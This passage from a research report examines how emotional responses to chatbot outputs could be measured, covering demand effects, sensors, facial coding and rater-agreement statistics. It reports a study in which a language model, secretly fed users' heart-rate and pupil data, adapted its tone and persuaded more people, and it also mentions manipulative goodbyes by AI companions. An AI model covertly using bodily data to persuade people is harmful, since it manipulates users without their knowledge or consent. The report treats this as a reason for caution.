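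In the 2011 averages, the Velten procedure has an effect of 0.50, about half that of film. This would be a reasonable single estimate for reading, though a generous one, because Velten's readers were trying to be moved. An effect of 0.50 would mean that about 69 in 100 readers end up above the neutral average, compared with 50 if reading had no effect.

### Reporting what the experimenter seems to want

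Participants who watch a lion cub nudge his dead father and then fill in a questionnaire about sadness can guess the purpose of the study. Psychologists call cues that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics. They matter a great deal here because nearly all of the figures above are self-reports. Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that controlled for demand or hid their purpose from participants. They also found smaller effects on behaviour than on self-reports, but the effects on behaviour were still above zero, so they concluded that demand explains only part of the result.

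The most direct way to measure demand is to tell some participants what the experimenter expects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated expectations openly. On average, these manipulations moved responses 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. But the effect in a new study could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, since some people apparently resist being influenced.

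Other experiments also disagree about whether participants' beliefs about the hypothesis affect their answers. In *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects of facial feedback on emotional experience*, students in the United States and Kenya posed happy or angry faces after being told that this would affect their feelings, that it would not, or nothing at all. What they were told changed the size of the effect, but the poses still influenced their reports. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that revealing the hypothesis made no difference in tests with 2,254 people. By contrast, *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) reports that people gave the answers predicted by a hypothesis about a virtual-reality illusion even when they had not experienced the illusion.

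An average of 0.21 matters little for a film with an effect of 1.69, but it could account for the entire effect of a chatbot reply. If a consoling message appears to move readers by 0.2 standard deviations, the experimenter may have measured only their willingness to help. This problem has already come up in research on AI companions. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* compared AI messages that differed in how they talked about the user's own abilities and about coming back to the AI, then used a questionnaire that asked about much the same things. The researchers acknowledge that participants may partly have repeated the wording they had just read, and the effects shrank when they removed the questions closest to the messages. As a sensible precaution, they also measured emotional recovery during a separate task without the AI.

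Demand can also produce real feelings. A viewer who is told that a scene is sad may let herself be saddened by it. Her report is then honest, but the instruction caused some of the sadness that researchers attribute to the film.

### What carries over to chatbots

The experimental design also works well for testing AI outputs. A maker could ask one group to rate several plain acknowledgements, then randomly give a separate group of bereaved users either the speaker's condolence or the chosen acknowledgement, matched for length and voice. It could also ask about things other than sadness and comfort to make the purpose harder to guess.

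The effect sizes from these experiments are a poor guide to the effects of AI outputs, because experimenters choose their strongest material. Zhang and colleagues used the photographs with the most extreme ratings, and Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues used the 15 most positive and 15 most negative statements from their first experiment. The results therefore show close to the strongest effect a picture or sentence can have, whereas most chatbot replies are about everyday topics such as recipes and train times. Experimenters also give instructions that chatbot users don't receive. Uhrig and colleagues, for example, told their students to look intensely at the screen and not to look away even if they wanted to.

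Some differences point the other way. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues screened out people with recent depression from their second experiment, and gave participants who had been through the sad version a cheerful one afterwards. A companion chatbot also talks to depressed people, and about their own lives. It is less clear that personal material has a stronger effect. Mageras and colleagues matched some viewers to a film that suited what they said made them happy, and those viewers gained no more than the others. But choosing a film this way is less personal than replying to what someone has just confided.

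Interaction may matter more. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of four ways to make people angry: a film, a stressful interview, a punishment and harassment. Participants reported similar anger in all four, but the interview and the harassment had the largest effects on the heart and circulation. People did the interviewing and harassing, so the result may not hold for a machine, but it is a reason not to assume that chatbots affect people the way films do.

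Interaction also undermines the neutral comparison. A film is the same for every viewer, but a user who receives a condolence will reply differently from one who receives a plain acknowledgement, and their conversations then diverge. By the third turn, a difference in how they feel may come as much from their own replies as from what the speaker said.

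## How an emotional response is recorded

Besides asking people how they feel, psychologists record sweat, heartbeats, pupils, faces and behaviour, partly because it is harder for people to change their pulse than their answers to please an experimenter. All of these methods record things that tend to accompany feelings rather than the feelings themselves, and their results often conflict.

### Asking the user

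The Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM) has three rows of cartoon figures, for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels), though some studies use only the first two. In the valence row the figure's expression runs from a frown to a smile, and in the arousal row a burst in its stomach grows. People pick one figure from each row, often on a nine-point scale. The faces are easy to understand, but Toet and van Erp (2020), in *The EmojiGrid as a rating tool for the affective appraisal of touch*, warn that people often misread the burst, and that those who don't understand "arousal" tend to repeat their valence answer. Toet and van Erp had 65 people use the SAM to rate videos of 25 kinds of touch, then compared the average ratings with those from an earlier study of the same videos. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.98 for valence but only 0.59 for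 arousal.

Mood checklists contain words for feelings, and people rate how strongly they feel each one. The best known, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), has ten pleasant words such as "enthusiastic" and ten unpleasant ones such as "upset", each rated from 1 to 5. Its standard version includes neither "calm" nor "sad", so it could easily miss the effect of a lullaby or a condolence.

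A slider lets people choose any value in a range, such as 0 to 100. *Reliability of web-based affective auditory stimulus presentation* (Seow and Hauser, 2021) used sliders to test how consistent each person's ratings were. In a single online session, 84 people heard 15 sounds, ranging from a scream to a piano melody, twice at each of two volumes. The average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.89 for valence and 0.79 for arousal.

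Those figures are high partly because the sounds were so different. Almost anyone will rate a scream below a piano melody both times. For a single sound at full volume, the correlation across people between first and second ratings averaged 0.70 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. These single-sound correlations are a better guide to chatbot replies, which mostly differ from one another far less than a scream differs from a piano melody. Suppose people's valence ratings of one sound have a standard deviation of 14 points, close to that for a recording of cicadas, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.70. If the ratings follow a bell curve, more than a third of people will shift by at least 10 points between two identical presentations. With *d* set at 10 points, all of them would count as having responded to a change, even though the sound was the same.

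Self-reports also usually come after the event is over, and the question interrupts whatever the person was feeling. People could use a slider to rate their feelings continuously during a film, but hardly during a conversation. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) add in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that people with a condition called alexithymia cannot put their feelings into words.

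### Sweat, heartbeat and pupils

Skin conductance measures how easily a tiny current passes between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or palm. Sweat makes it rise, typically one to three seconds after an event. A camera can record pupil size in millimetres, and pupils react within a second or two. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size are more specific to arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity are more specific to valence.

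Words on a screen can produce a measurable physical response. Patel, Dixit and Bhagat (2025), in *Autonomic arousal to emojis*, recorded the skin conductance of 100 people during a task that paired emotional words with matching or clashing emojis. Skin conductance was higher in both conditions than in a neutral one. The clash can't explain the increase when word and emoji matched, but mental effort might, because the task required concentration and effort also makes people sweat. Pupil size also changes with mental effort, as well as with light.

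Heart rate is easier to collect because many watches measure it, but it is harder to link to a single sentence. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* describes studies in which researchers averaged bodily signals over periods of half a second to five minutes, most often 30 to 60 seconds. A minute may include several turns of a conversation. Speaking also affects heart rate, which complicates measurement when people talk to the device being tested.

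*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults to examine whether bodily signals such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance can identify an emotion. It analysed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral conditions separately. Average activity rose on 59.4 per cent of the measures across the emotions, but the pattern of rises did not clearly separate one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a good deal between studies, and the method used to induce it, such as film or imagery, explained little of that variation.

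An earlier review by Sylvia Kreibig appears to contradict this. *Towards PPG-based anger detection* reports that Kreibig reviewed 134 studies and found that most agreed on the direction of several changes in anger, including a faster heart rate. But those changes were relative to a neutral baseline, so a faster heart rate would not identify anger if fear also speeds up the heart.

Defenders of distinct bodily patterns also reply that laboratory methods are too weak to reveal the patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers them some support, because certain brief bodily states clustered in some emotional film clips more than in others. But its participants were healthy older adults who all saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or order may have contributed. The results of the 2018 analysis, meanwhile, favour the theory of one of its senior authors,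 Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading constructionist.

This dispute may matter less for the chatbot laws than for psychology. The phrase "emotional responses" doesn't require anyone to name the emotion, so a signal that reliably tracked arousal would be useful even if it could not distinguish fear from delight. Siegel and colleagues left arousal and valence to a separate report, so their result doesn't rule out such a signal. But arousal is not always emotional, since mental arithmetic also raises it. An emotional response can also lower arousal, as when a lullaby calms a child.

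### The face

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. Researchers usually place them over the muscle that draws the brows together and the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth. EMG can pick up contractions too small to see, often within half a second. But *Facial EMG Responses to Emotional Expressions Are Related to Emotion Perception Ability* notes that facial muscles also respond to effort and mental load, so a user may frown because an answer is complicated. The electrodes can graze the skin, and people tolerate only a few. Barrett and colleagues found 123 studies that used facial EMG, none of which recorded natural facial movements in everyday life.

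Cameras are less intrusive. Under the Facial Action Coding System, coders mark which of several dozen small facial movements appear in each video frame, such as raised inner brows, and how strong each one is. Coders need weeks of training, and agreement between experts on individual movements is close to 0.80. Software is much faster. In 2017 it matched expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images, but less than 83 per cent of the time in a contest that used everyday images. Software has probably improved since, but detecting a frown more accurately does not show whether the person is unhappy.

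Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial expressions are not reliable enough to diagnose an emotion. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the correlation between the expected facial expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.32, meaning that one accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in the other. On average, people made the full expected expression in only 19 per cent of emotional episodes. Most studies did not report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the cheek-raising smile that many psychologists regard as a sign of real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

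The best evidence for measuring emotion from facial expressions comes from averages across people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports how participants in North America, Europe and Japan responded to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very accurately, although individuals' expressions varied widely. A maker with cameras and many volunteers might therefore be able to rank its speaker's outputs by how strongly they move people on average. But calculating the elicitation rate means counting individuals, so the maker has to judge each person's response correctly.

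### What the user does next

The user's next message is one record of her reaction, and the operator already has it. If a smart speaker consoles its owner and she replies "that made me cry", few people would want physiological measurements to confirm it. Most replies are less informative. She might say "thanks" because she is comforted or out of politeness, and if she asks for the news, she may have felt nothing or may want to change the subject. Written replies show the emotion a user expresses, which may differ from what she feels. The same is true of the chat logs that researchers analyze with automatic classifiers.

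Nonverbal behaviour is no easier to interpret. In the Harvard experiments on manipulative goodbyes, people who stayed longer were sometimes angry, so time spent in a conversation doesn't show whether someone felt anything or whether the feeling was pleasant. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* describes a similar dispute over fear. Some researchers treat freezing or fleeing as a measure of what an animal or person feels, but evidence from both suggests that defensive behaviour is flexible.

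### How far the measures agree

Psychologists have had trouble finding coherence, which is agreement between a person's feelings, bodily responses and behaviour during an emotion. A measure of one may therefore not be a substitute for measures of the others. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, write that experiments comparing feelings with bodily responses "provide little evidence of coherence", though they add that many of those experiments looked at one signal at a time.

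Face-reading software generally matches self-reports better than skin conductance does. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* describes research on people using tutoring software, in which face-reading software matched self-reports 75.6 per cent of the time after the researchers grouped similar emotions together. The figure was 84 per cent for happiness and 7 per cent for surprise. Skin conductance matched self-reports only 41 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher when people reported strong feelings. This is a problem for a law that sets no minimum intensity, because the instruments are most likely to conflict on the mildest responses.

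Other studies show much the same ordering. *Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum* mentions correlations as high as 0.74 between expression and feeling in people without autism, but only moderate ones between expression and bodily arousal. One explanation, set out in *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being*, is that people have a fast, automatic system that drives the body and a slower, more deliberate one that shapes behaviour and reports. Measures would then agree only if they reflected the same system. This can't fully explain the results, because facial expressions and self-reports can disagree too. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* cites an experiment in which sad films raised people's ratings of sadness but did not make their faces any sadder.

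### Why self-report is still the standard

Since the measures conflict, the person's own report is usually given priority. The statutes are about what a user feels, and only the user has direct access to that. If a user says the condolence comforted her, but her palms stayed dry, it would be odd to conclude that she was not comforted.

Researchers also depend on self-report to validate the other instruments. To find out how anger affects the heart, a researcher must first establish who is angry. Barrett and colleagues point out that this nearly always means asking the participants or relying on somebody's judgement that the stimulus worked. A sensor tuned to match people's ratings inherits the errors in those ratings, and agreement with them cannot show that the sensor is more accurate than the ratings.

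Sensors are still useful. As the previous section explained, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations might reflect only a wish to help the experimenter. If skin conductance also rose more after the condolence than after a plain acknowledgement of the same length, that explanation would be less likely. Sensors and behaviour are also the main evidence about people who can't answer questions. If the daughter who hears the lullaby is two years old, a heart rate that slows as she stops crying is better evidence than a questionnaire her mother fills in for her.

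### Recording people as they talk to machines

Two recent experiments recorded users' bodies during conversations with an artificial partner. In *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues had 23 university students and staff talk with an animated "digital human" about emotional photographs. A cap recorded brain activity, and sensors on one hand recorded skin conductance and pulse. Every five seconds, software used the last 20 seconds of data to classify the person's arousal and valence as high or low. In one condition the digital human did not use this result, and in the other it mirrored the emotion and chose a suitable reply. The replies came from a prepared set, not from a language model.

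After each conversation, people rated their own arousal and valence (how pleasant they felt). Predictions from the combined signals matched those ratings 69.1 per cent of the time for arousal and 57.3 per cent for valence. Guessing would score 50 per cent if the ratings were split evenly between high and low, and more if the split were uneven, so the valence figure may be no better than chance. This fits the view that bodily signals follow arousal more closely than valence.

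Skin conductance also peaked higher with the mirroring version. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that people found it more joyful and engaging, but also report that some participants were nervous and found an empathetic machine "weird". Either reaction would make people sweat. Both are emotional responses, so the difference might not matter to a court, but a maker could not tell from the sensor whether its product comforts people or unsettles them.

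The second experiment used a real language model. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets with built-in heart-rate sensors and eye cameras. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

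Before participants were told, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Sensing was always paired with the instruction to adapt, so either could have caused the difference.

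The experiment measured persuasion and used heart rate and pupil size as inputs to the chatbot. Wei and colleagues describe these signals as ambiguous indicators, "not direct measurements of emotion", and measured emotion separately by questionnaire. SAM ratings of valence and arousal did not differ significantly between conditions, and negative mood was slightly higher with sensing, at the edge of significance. These results don't show that the conversations had no emotional effect, because all four were arguments, with no neutral conversation for comparison, and 24 people are too few to reveal a small effect.

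### Collecting the data from real users

Both experiments had ethics approval and used volunteers. A company that wanted the same data from its customers would have to comply with privacy laws, which differ between states. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, counts vital signs as health data, which a company generally may not collect without consent unless it needs the data to provide something the customer asked for. A speaker maker that monitored customers' pulses to qualify for an exemption from a different Washington law could therefore have to comply with this act. Customers who agreed to the monitoring might also be unusually comfortable with it, and so might not represent users in general.

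Wei and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the data that would show whether a chatbot affects people emotionally might also help it persuade them. Wei and colleagues recommend that systems show when they are using bodily data, let people turn off the sensing without losing the service, and keep a log of what the model received. The last column of the table assumes informed consent wherever an operator collects new data.

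| Instrument | Does it show an emotional response? | Could an operator collect it lawfully and at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Yes, more directly than anything else, but with bias and noise | Yes, through surveys or questions in the app, though many users will ignore them |
| Skin conductance | It shows arousal, which may come from effort | In studies; few users wear a suitable sensor |
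| Heart rate | It shows bodily change, which may come from talking or moving | From users who own a watch or headset and agree to share the data |
| Facial muscle activity | It suggests a pleasant or unpleasant reaction, but also responds to effort | Only in a laboratory |
| Pupil size | It shows arousal, but also responds to light and effort | From users of eye-tracking headsets, not from a speaker |
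| Coded facial expression | Weakly for one person, better for the average of many | Only on devices with a camera |
| The user's next message | Only if she writes about her feelings, and then indirectly | Easily, since the operator already receives it, but analysing it may need a separate legal basis |

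## How far people agree, and how agreement is calculated

A company that makes a smart speaker can ask only a sample of people how the condolence made them feel. To judge how well their answers apply to other users, it has to measure how much those people agree. It can choose from several statistical measures of agreement, which can give very different figures for the same ratings.

### Agreement on categories

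Suppose two people label ten of the speaker's replies as emotional or neutral. Both call the same five emotional and the same three neutral. They split on the other two, each calling a different one emotional. They agree 80 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed on some replies by luck. Each says "emotional" six times in ten. If they gave out labels at random at that rate, both would say "emotional" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of replies and "neutral" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, or 52 per cent in all. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

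κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

*A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa extends this to three or more raters by averaging the agreement over every pair.

Now suppose the two people call the same eight replies emotional and again split on the last two. They still agree 80 per cent of the time. But each now calls nine of the ten replies emotional, so they would be expected to agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa drops to −0.11. The low score is reasonable, because two people who call nearly everything emotional have not shown that they can tell which replies are. Low kappa despite high agreement would be common under a literal reading of the chatbot laws, because most outputs would fall into one category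 if a moment's irritation counted as a response.

### Agreement on scores

Kappa suits categories, but on an intensity scale it treats ratings of 7 and 8 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 8. *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) advises against using it for emotion ratings on numerical scales.

Krippendorff's alpha allows for the size of a disagreement. It compares *D*ₒ, the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, with *D*ₑ, the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set:

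α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For scores, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference. Suppose two people rate the intensity of three replies from 1 to 9, giving the first 1 and 2, the second 4 and 4, and the third 8 and 7. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so their average, *D*ₒ, is 0.67. The six ratings form 15 possible pairs, whose squared differences average 14.93. This is *D*ₑ, so alpha is 0.96. If the numbers were only names for categories, every mismatch would count as 1. *D*ₒ would still be 0.67, but *D*ₑ would be 0.93 and alpha only 0.29. Alpha therefore works for both categories and scores, but only if the analyst specifies which kind the data are.

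The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for scores. It is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + all other variance)

In the same example, the estimated variance between replies is 8.92 and the remaining variance is 0.33, so the ICC is 8.92 / 9.25, or 0.96.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in several forms. Some people give high ratings to everything, and one form counts that habit as disagreement while another ignores it. A more important choice is whether the ICC measures the reliability of one person's rating or of the average of many people's ratings. Papers often report the ICC for the average, which is nearly always much higher.

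An ICC also depends on how varied the items are. A developer that tests only recipes and weather reports will get a low ICC, because the replies hardly differ in how much emotion they elicit. Adding a recording of a scream would raise the ICC even if raters agreed no more closely on the original items.

### From one rater to an average

If people's deviations from the typical rating are independent, averaging *k* raters leaves the variance between items as it was and divides the other variance by *k*. Putting that into the definition of the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where *R*₁ is single-rater reliability and *R*ₖ is the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

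*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

With a single-rater reliability of 0.20, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of 20 has 0.83. The formula also works backwards, from a published average to a single rater:

*R*₁ = *R*ₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*ₖ)

A third version gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability *T*:

*k* = *T*(1 − *R*₁) / (*R*₁(1 − *T*))

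More raters do not remove an error that they all share, such as a wish to please the experimenter.

### A worked case

Şen-Alpay, Keitel and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil- and gaze dynamics track emotion content in naturalistic speech*, played 100 people two TED talks, one about being fat and happy and the other about depression, split into 101 excerpts of 7 to 22 seconds. After each excerpt, listeners used one slider to answer "How did the last speech chunk make you feel?", from very negative to very positive, and another to answer "How intense was your emotional response to the speech chunk?" Both questions are about the listener's feelings, not the speaker's, and the second is very close to the wording of the chatbot laws.

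The averaged ratings had an ICC of 0.99 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, which Şen-Alpay and colleagues describe as excellent and good. Those figures are for the average of all 100 listeners. For one listener, the formula gives:

- valence: 0.99 / (100 − 99 × 0.99) = 0.50
- arousal: 0.87 / (100 − 99 × 0.87) = 0.06

Differences between the excerpts accounted for about half the variation in individual valence ratings, but only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual arousal ratings. To reach a reliability of 0.90, a researcher would need about 10 raters for valence and about 135 for arousal. The confidence interval for arousal reliability runs from 0.83 to 0.90, so the number of raters needed could be anywhere from 100 to about 185.

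Agreement on arousal is so low partly because the excerpts were similar in intensity. Their average intensity ranged only from 46 to 73 out of 100, while average valence ranged from −70 to 59 on a scale from −100 to 100. The published figures imply that individual intensity ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points around an excerpt's average, while the standard deviation of the averages was only 6 or 7 points. Some of the variation among individual ratings came from people who rated everything high or everything low. The form of the ICC that ignores this tendency is about 0.08 for one listener, and by that measure a reliability of 0.90 requires about 110 raters. This form may be fairer to a maker that compares each user's response with the same user's neutral baseline, since subtracting the baseline also removes some of the tendency to rate high or low.

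### Sounds and photographs

People agree much more when the material varies more. The 84 people in Seow and Hauser's experiment, who also rated their own feelings, had an ICC of 0.73 for valence and 0.51 for arousal. Seow and Hauser don't say whether these figures are for one rater or for the average of all 84, but only the first is plausible. If they were for the average, one person's valence rating would have a reliability of about 0.03. That is too low for ratings that averaged about 8 out of 100 for the worst scream and about 89 for the piano melody, with standard deviations of only 12 and 11 points.

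In *Mapping social relevance in affective scenes* (Mitschke, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), 424 people rated photographs, giving about 68 ratings for each of 296 pictures. They imagined being in the scene and rated how pleasant that would be, which is not quite the same as rating a felt or a perceived emotion. They also rated how active or calm taking part would be, which is roughly similar to arousal. The average ratings had ICCs of 0.99 for pleasantness and 0.98 for activity. Mitschke and colleagues chose pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, and they note that a more uniform set would have lowered these figures.

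The table converts the agreement figures from all three studies to single-rater values. The pleasantness figures for talks and photographs are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| Material | Pleasantness, one rater | Raters needed for 0.90 | Arousal or activity, one rater | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk excerpts | 0.50 | 10 | 0.06 | 135 |
| Sounds | 0.73 | 4 | 0.51 | 9 |
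| Photographs | 0.59 | 7 | 0.42 | 13 |

A chatbot's replies are probably more like the talk excerpts than like a mixture of screams and piano music. A developer that wanted reliable intensity scores would therefore probably need about a hundred people to rate each reply, which is not feasible for a chatbot that produces millions of different sentences.

### Is this sentence emotional?

The legal phrase suggests a yes-or-no question, and researchers who build labelled text datasets have asked several versions of it. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had three students decide, from their own point of view, whether 700 English sentences were emotional or neutral. All three agreed on 392 sentences, or 56 per cent. Kappa for pairs of students ranged from 0.30 to 0.43, and Fleiss's kappa for all three was 0.34.

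The students also scored each sentence they called emotional from 1 to 3 for intensity. When Troiano and colleagues counted only scores of 3 as emotional, the number of unanimous sentences rose to 626, but nearly all the extra agreement was about which sentences were not strongly emotional. The students agreed that a sentence was strongly emotional in only seven of the 626 cases, and kappa fell slightly, to 0.30. This suggests that a court could not fix the legal test by raising the minimum intensity until people agreed.

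Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019), in *GoodNewsEveryone*, came closest to the statutory wording when they asked three people about each of 9,932 news headlines, "Do you think the headline would stir up an emotion in readers?" Pairs of people gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. These figures imply that one of the two answers made up about 78 per cent of the total, so people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed nearly as often. Agreement was higher on whether the headline itself contained an emotion, with a kappa of 0.34. The workers spent about 15 seconds on each headline, and slower readers might have agreed more. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that ordinary people can easily tell whether an output is likely to elicit emotion.

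Expert annotators can agree more closely. *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts* (2024) compared the labels of two experts with those of a third. The kappas were 0.65 and 0.68 on whether a passage was emotional. Agreement reached 0.79 on emotions that the text named outright, but was only 0.53 and 0.38 on emotions that it merely suggested. A flight cancellation notice is one of the harder cases, because it suggests emotions without naming them.

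Agreement is generally lower when people have to name the emotion. In *GoEmotions* (2020), a collection of Reddit comments, kappa was 0.75 for gratitude, which people tend to express in standard phrases, but 0.31 for anger and 0.10 for grief. *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports a kappa of 0.14 for lines of dialogue, and 0.008 for the first quarter of the work, when annotators chose from 37 labels.

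In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) used 2,640 posts from Vent, a social network whose users tag posts with their own emotions. Five readers saw each post and guessed the author's tag from 88 options. On average, 1.8 of the five chose the most common answer. The lowest possible score is 1, when all five differ, and random choices would average about 1.1. When the tags were grouped into nine broad categories, the average rose to 2.95, against about 1.9 for random choices. So the readers agreed roughly on what each author felt but seldom on the exact word for it. The chatbot laws don't require anyone to identify the specific emotion, but a court would have to if it limited "emotional responses" to certain emotions, such as attachment.

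### Writers, readers and imagined readers

The Vent readers judged perceived emotion, so their answers don't show whether the posts moved them. Buechel and Hahn have done the most direct work on this distinction. They borrow the example of a headline announcing that Italy beat France in the World Cup final. The journalist who wrote it was probably neutral, while Italian and French readers may have had strong and opposite reactions.

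Buechel and Hahn (2017) asked annotators to rate sentences from three perspectives: how the writer felt, how a reader would feel, and what emotion the text itself contained, with no particular person in mind. The writer's perspective gave the best annotations overall, although the result depended on the kind of text. For *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) then repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, collecting ratings of about 10,000 sentences from news, fiction, letters, blogs and other sources. Five people rated each sentence from the writer's perspective and five from the reader's.

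This time, individual ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the average from the reader's perspective (0.63) than from the writer's (0.61). But on a five-point scale, ratings from the reader's perspective were 0.39 points away from the average, compared with 0.34 for the writer's. They were also further from neutral, and where the two perspectives were equally emotional, Buechel and Hahn found no difference in distance from the average.

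The correlations are inflated because each average includes the rating being compared with it. Five unrelated ratings would each correlate at about 0.45 with their average. Buechel and Hahn's 2017 study describes how to avoid this by comparing each rater with the average of the others. Corrected for this overlap, the *EmoBank* figures suggest a single-rater reliability of roughly 0.4 for valence and 0.2 for arousal from the reader's perspective.

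*EmoBank* also used an imaginary reader. Its instructions asked raters what emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader, not what they felt themselves, partly to give the researchers a more objective basis for excluding careless workers. The headline question about stirring up an emotion in readers also asked for a prediction about other people. A judge who pictured an ordinary owner listening to the speaker would be making the same kind of prediction. Judges may agree on such a prediction and still be wrong about how owners feel.

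Asking about people's own reactions usually lowers agreement on categories. *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) compared asking annotators which emotions a word evokes with asking which emotions it is associated with. All five annotators agreed more often when asked about association, by over five percentage points on average, although agreement on fear and sadness was slightly higher with "evokes". The researchers suspect that "evokes" prompts people to draw on their own varied experiences. When Bostan and colleagues asked people which emotions they had felt while reading a headline, kappa was just 0.05.

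Felt emotion may not always be harder to agree on. Listeners to the talks and sounds reported their own feelings, and their valence ratings agreed better than *EmoBank*'s predictions about an average reader. The materials were very different, so the comparison can't show which question is better. But it suggests that people can agree on whether an experience was pleasant or unpleasant even when they can't agree on a label for the emotion.

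### Error or a real difference

If two people give different ratings, one of them may have misread the scale or moved the slider carelessly, or both may have accurately reported different feelings. None of the agreement statistics can separate error from a real difference in feeling, but asking the same people twice can help.

When Seow and Hauser's listeners rated the same sound twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.7. The correlation would have been close to zero if their disagreements had been pure noise, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement was repeatable. People's average ratings across all the sounds were even steadier, with a correlation of 0.87 between the first and second hearing. Some of this consistency could be memory, since both hearings took place in one session. A person can also habitually push sliders to the end without having stronger feelings than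 anyone else. Even so, most of the disagreement was probably not due to carelessness.

Researchers can also raise agreement through the instructions they give. In *PO-EMO* (Haider, Eger and colleagues, 2020), two trained annotators labelled the emotions that lines of poetry elicited in them. One tended to report more unease and annoyance, and the other more beauty and energy. Their kappas rose from around 0.3 to 0.5 to around 0.6 to 0.8 after the researchers told them to follow a set of agreed labels whenever they were in doubt. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed the focus on the reader's own response. The two women may have felt just as differently about the poems as before. The researchers asked untrained readers to decide for themselves, and the highest average kappa these readers reached was 0.32, between groups of five.

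A high kappa is not enough to show that a test measures felt emotion. In *NepEMO* (2025), a collection of Nepali Reddit posts, three annotators labelled emotion and sentiment with kappas of 0.87 to 0.94. A court shown figures like these should first ask what the annotators had to judge and what they were told to do when unsure.

The distinction matters because the elicitation rate should reflect real differences between people but not errors. If a condolence moves 30 users in 100 and does not move the others, agreement is poor, but the rate of 0.3 is correct. If those 30 only moved the slider carelessly, the true rate may be zero. Averaging removes much of the error from carelessness, but it also hides real differences. If Italian readers of the football headline report +60 and an equal number of French readers report −60, the average will be close to zero even in a large sample.

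For the talks, even a reliable average can be a poor guide to one person's response. If a researcher knew each excerpt's average exactly, the averages would correlate with a new listener's ratings at the square root of the single-rater reliability. That correlation is about 0.71 for valence and 0.25 for intensity, so the averages would account for about half the variation in individual valence ratings and 6 per cent of the variation in individual intensity ratings. Even with a thousand raters, a speaker's maker would still know very little about how strongly a particular owner will respond.

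## How much people differ in their reactions

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972 to study the reliability of tests, helps explain why an average predicts one owner's reaction so poorly. It divides the variation in ratings by source. Some of the speaker's outputs move people more than others do, and some people react more strongly than others to everything. Someone may also react to one output more strongly than either of those facts would predict. Psychologists call this a person-by-stimulus interaction. Whatever remains, such as a careless movement of the slider, is residual error. A single rating *X* is then:

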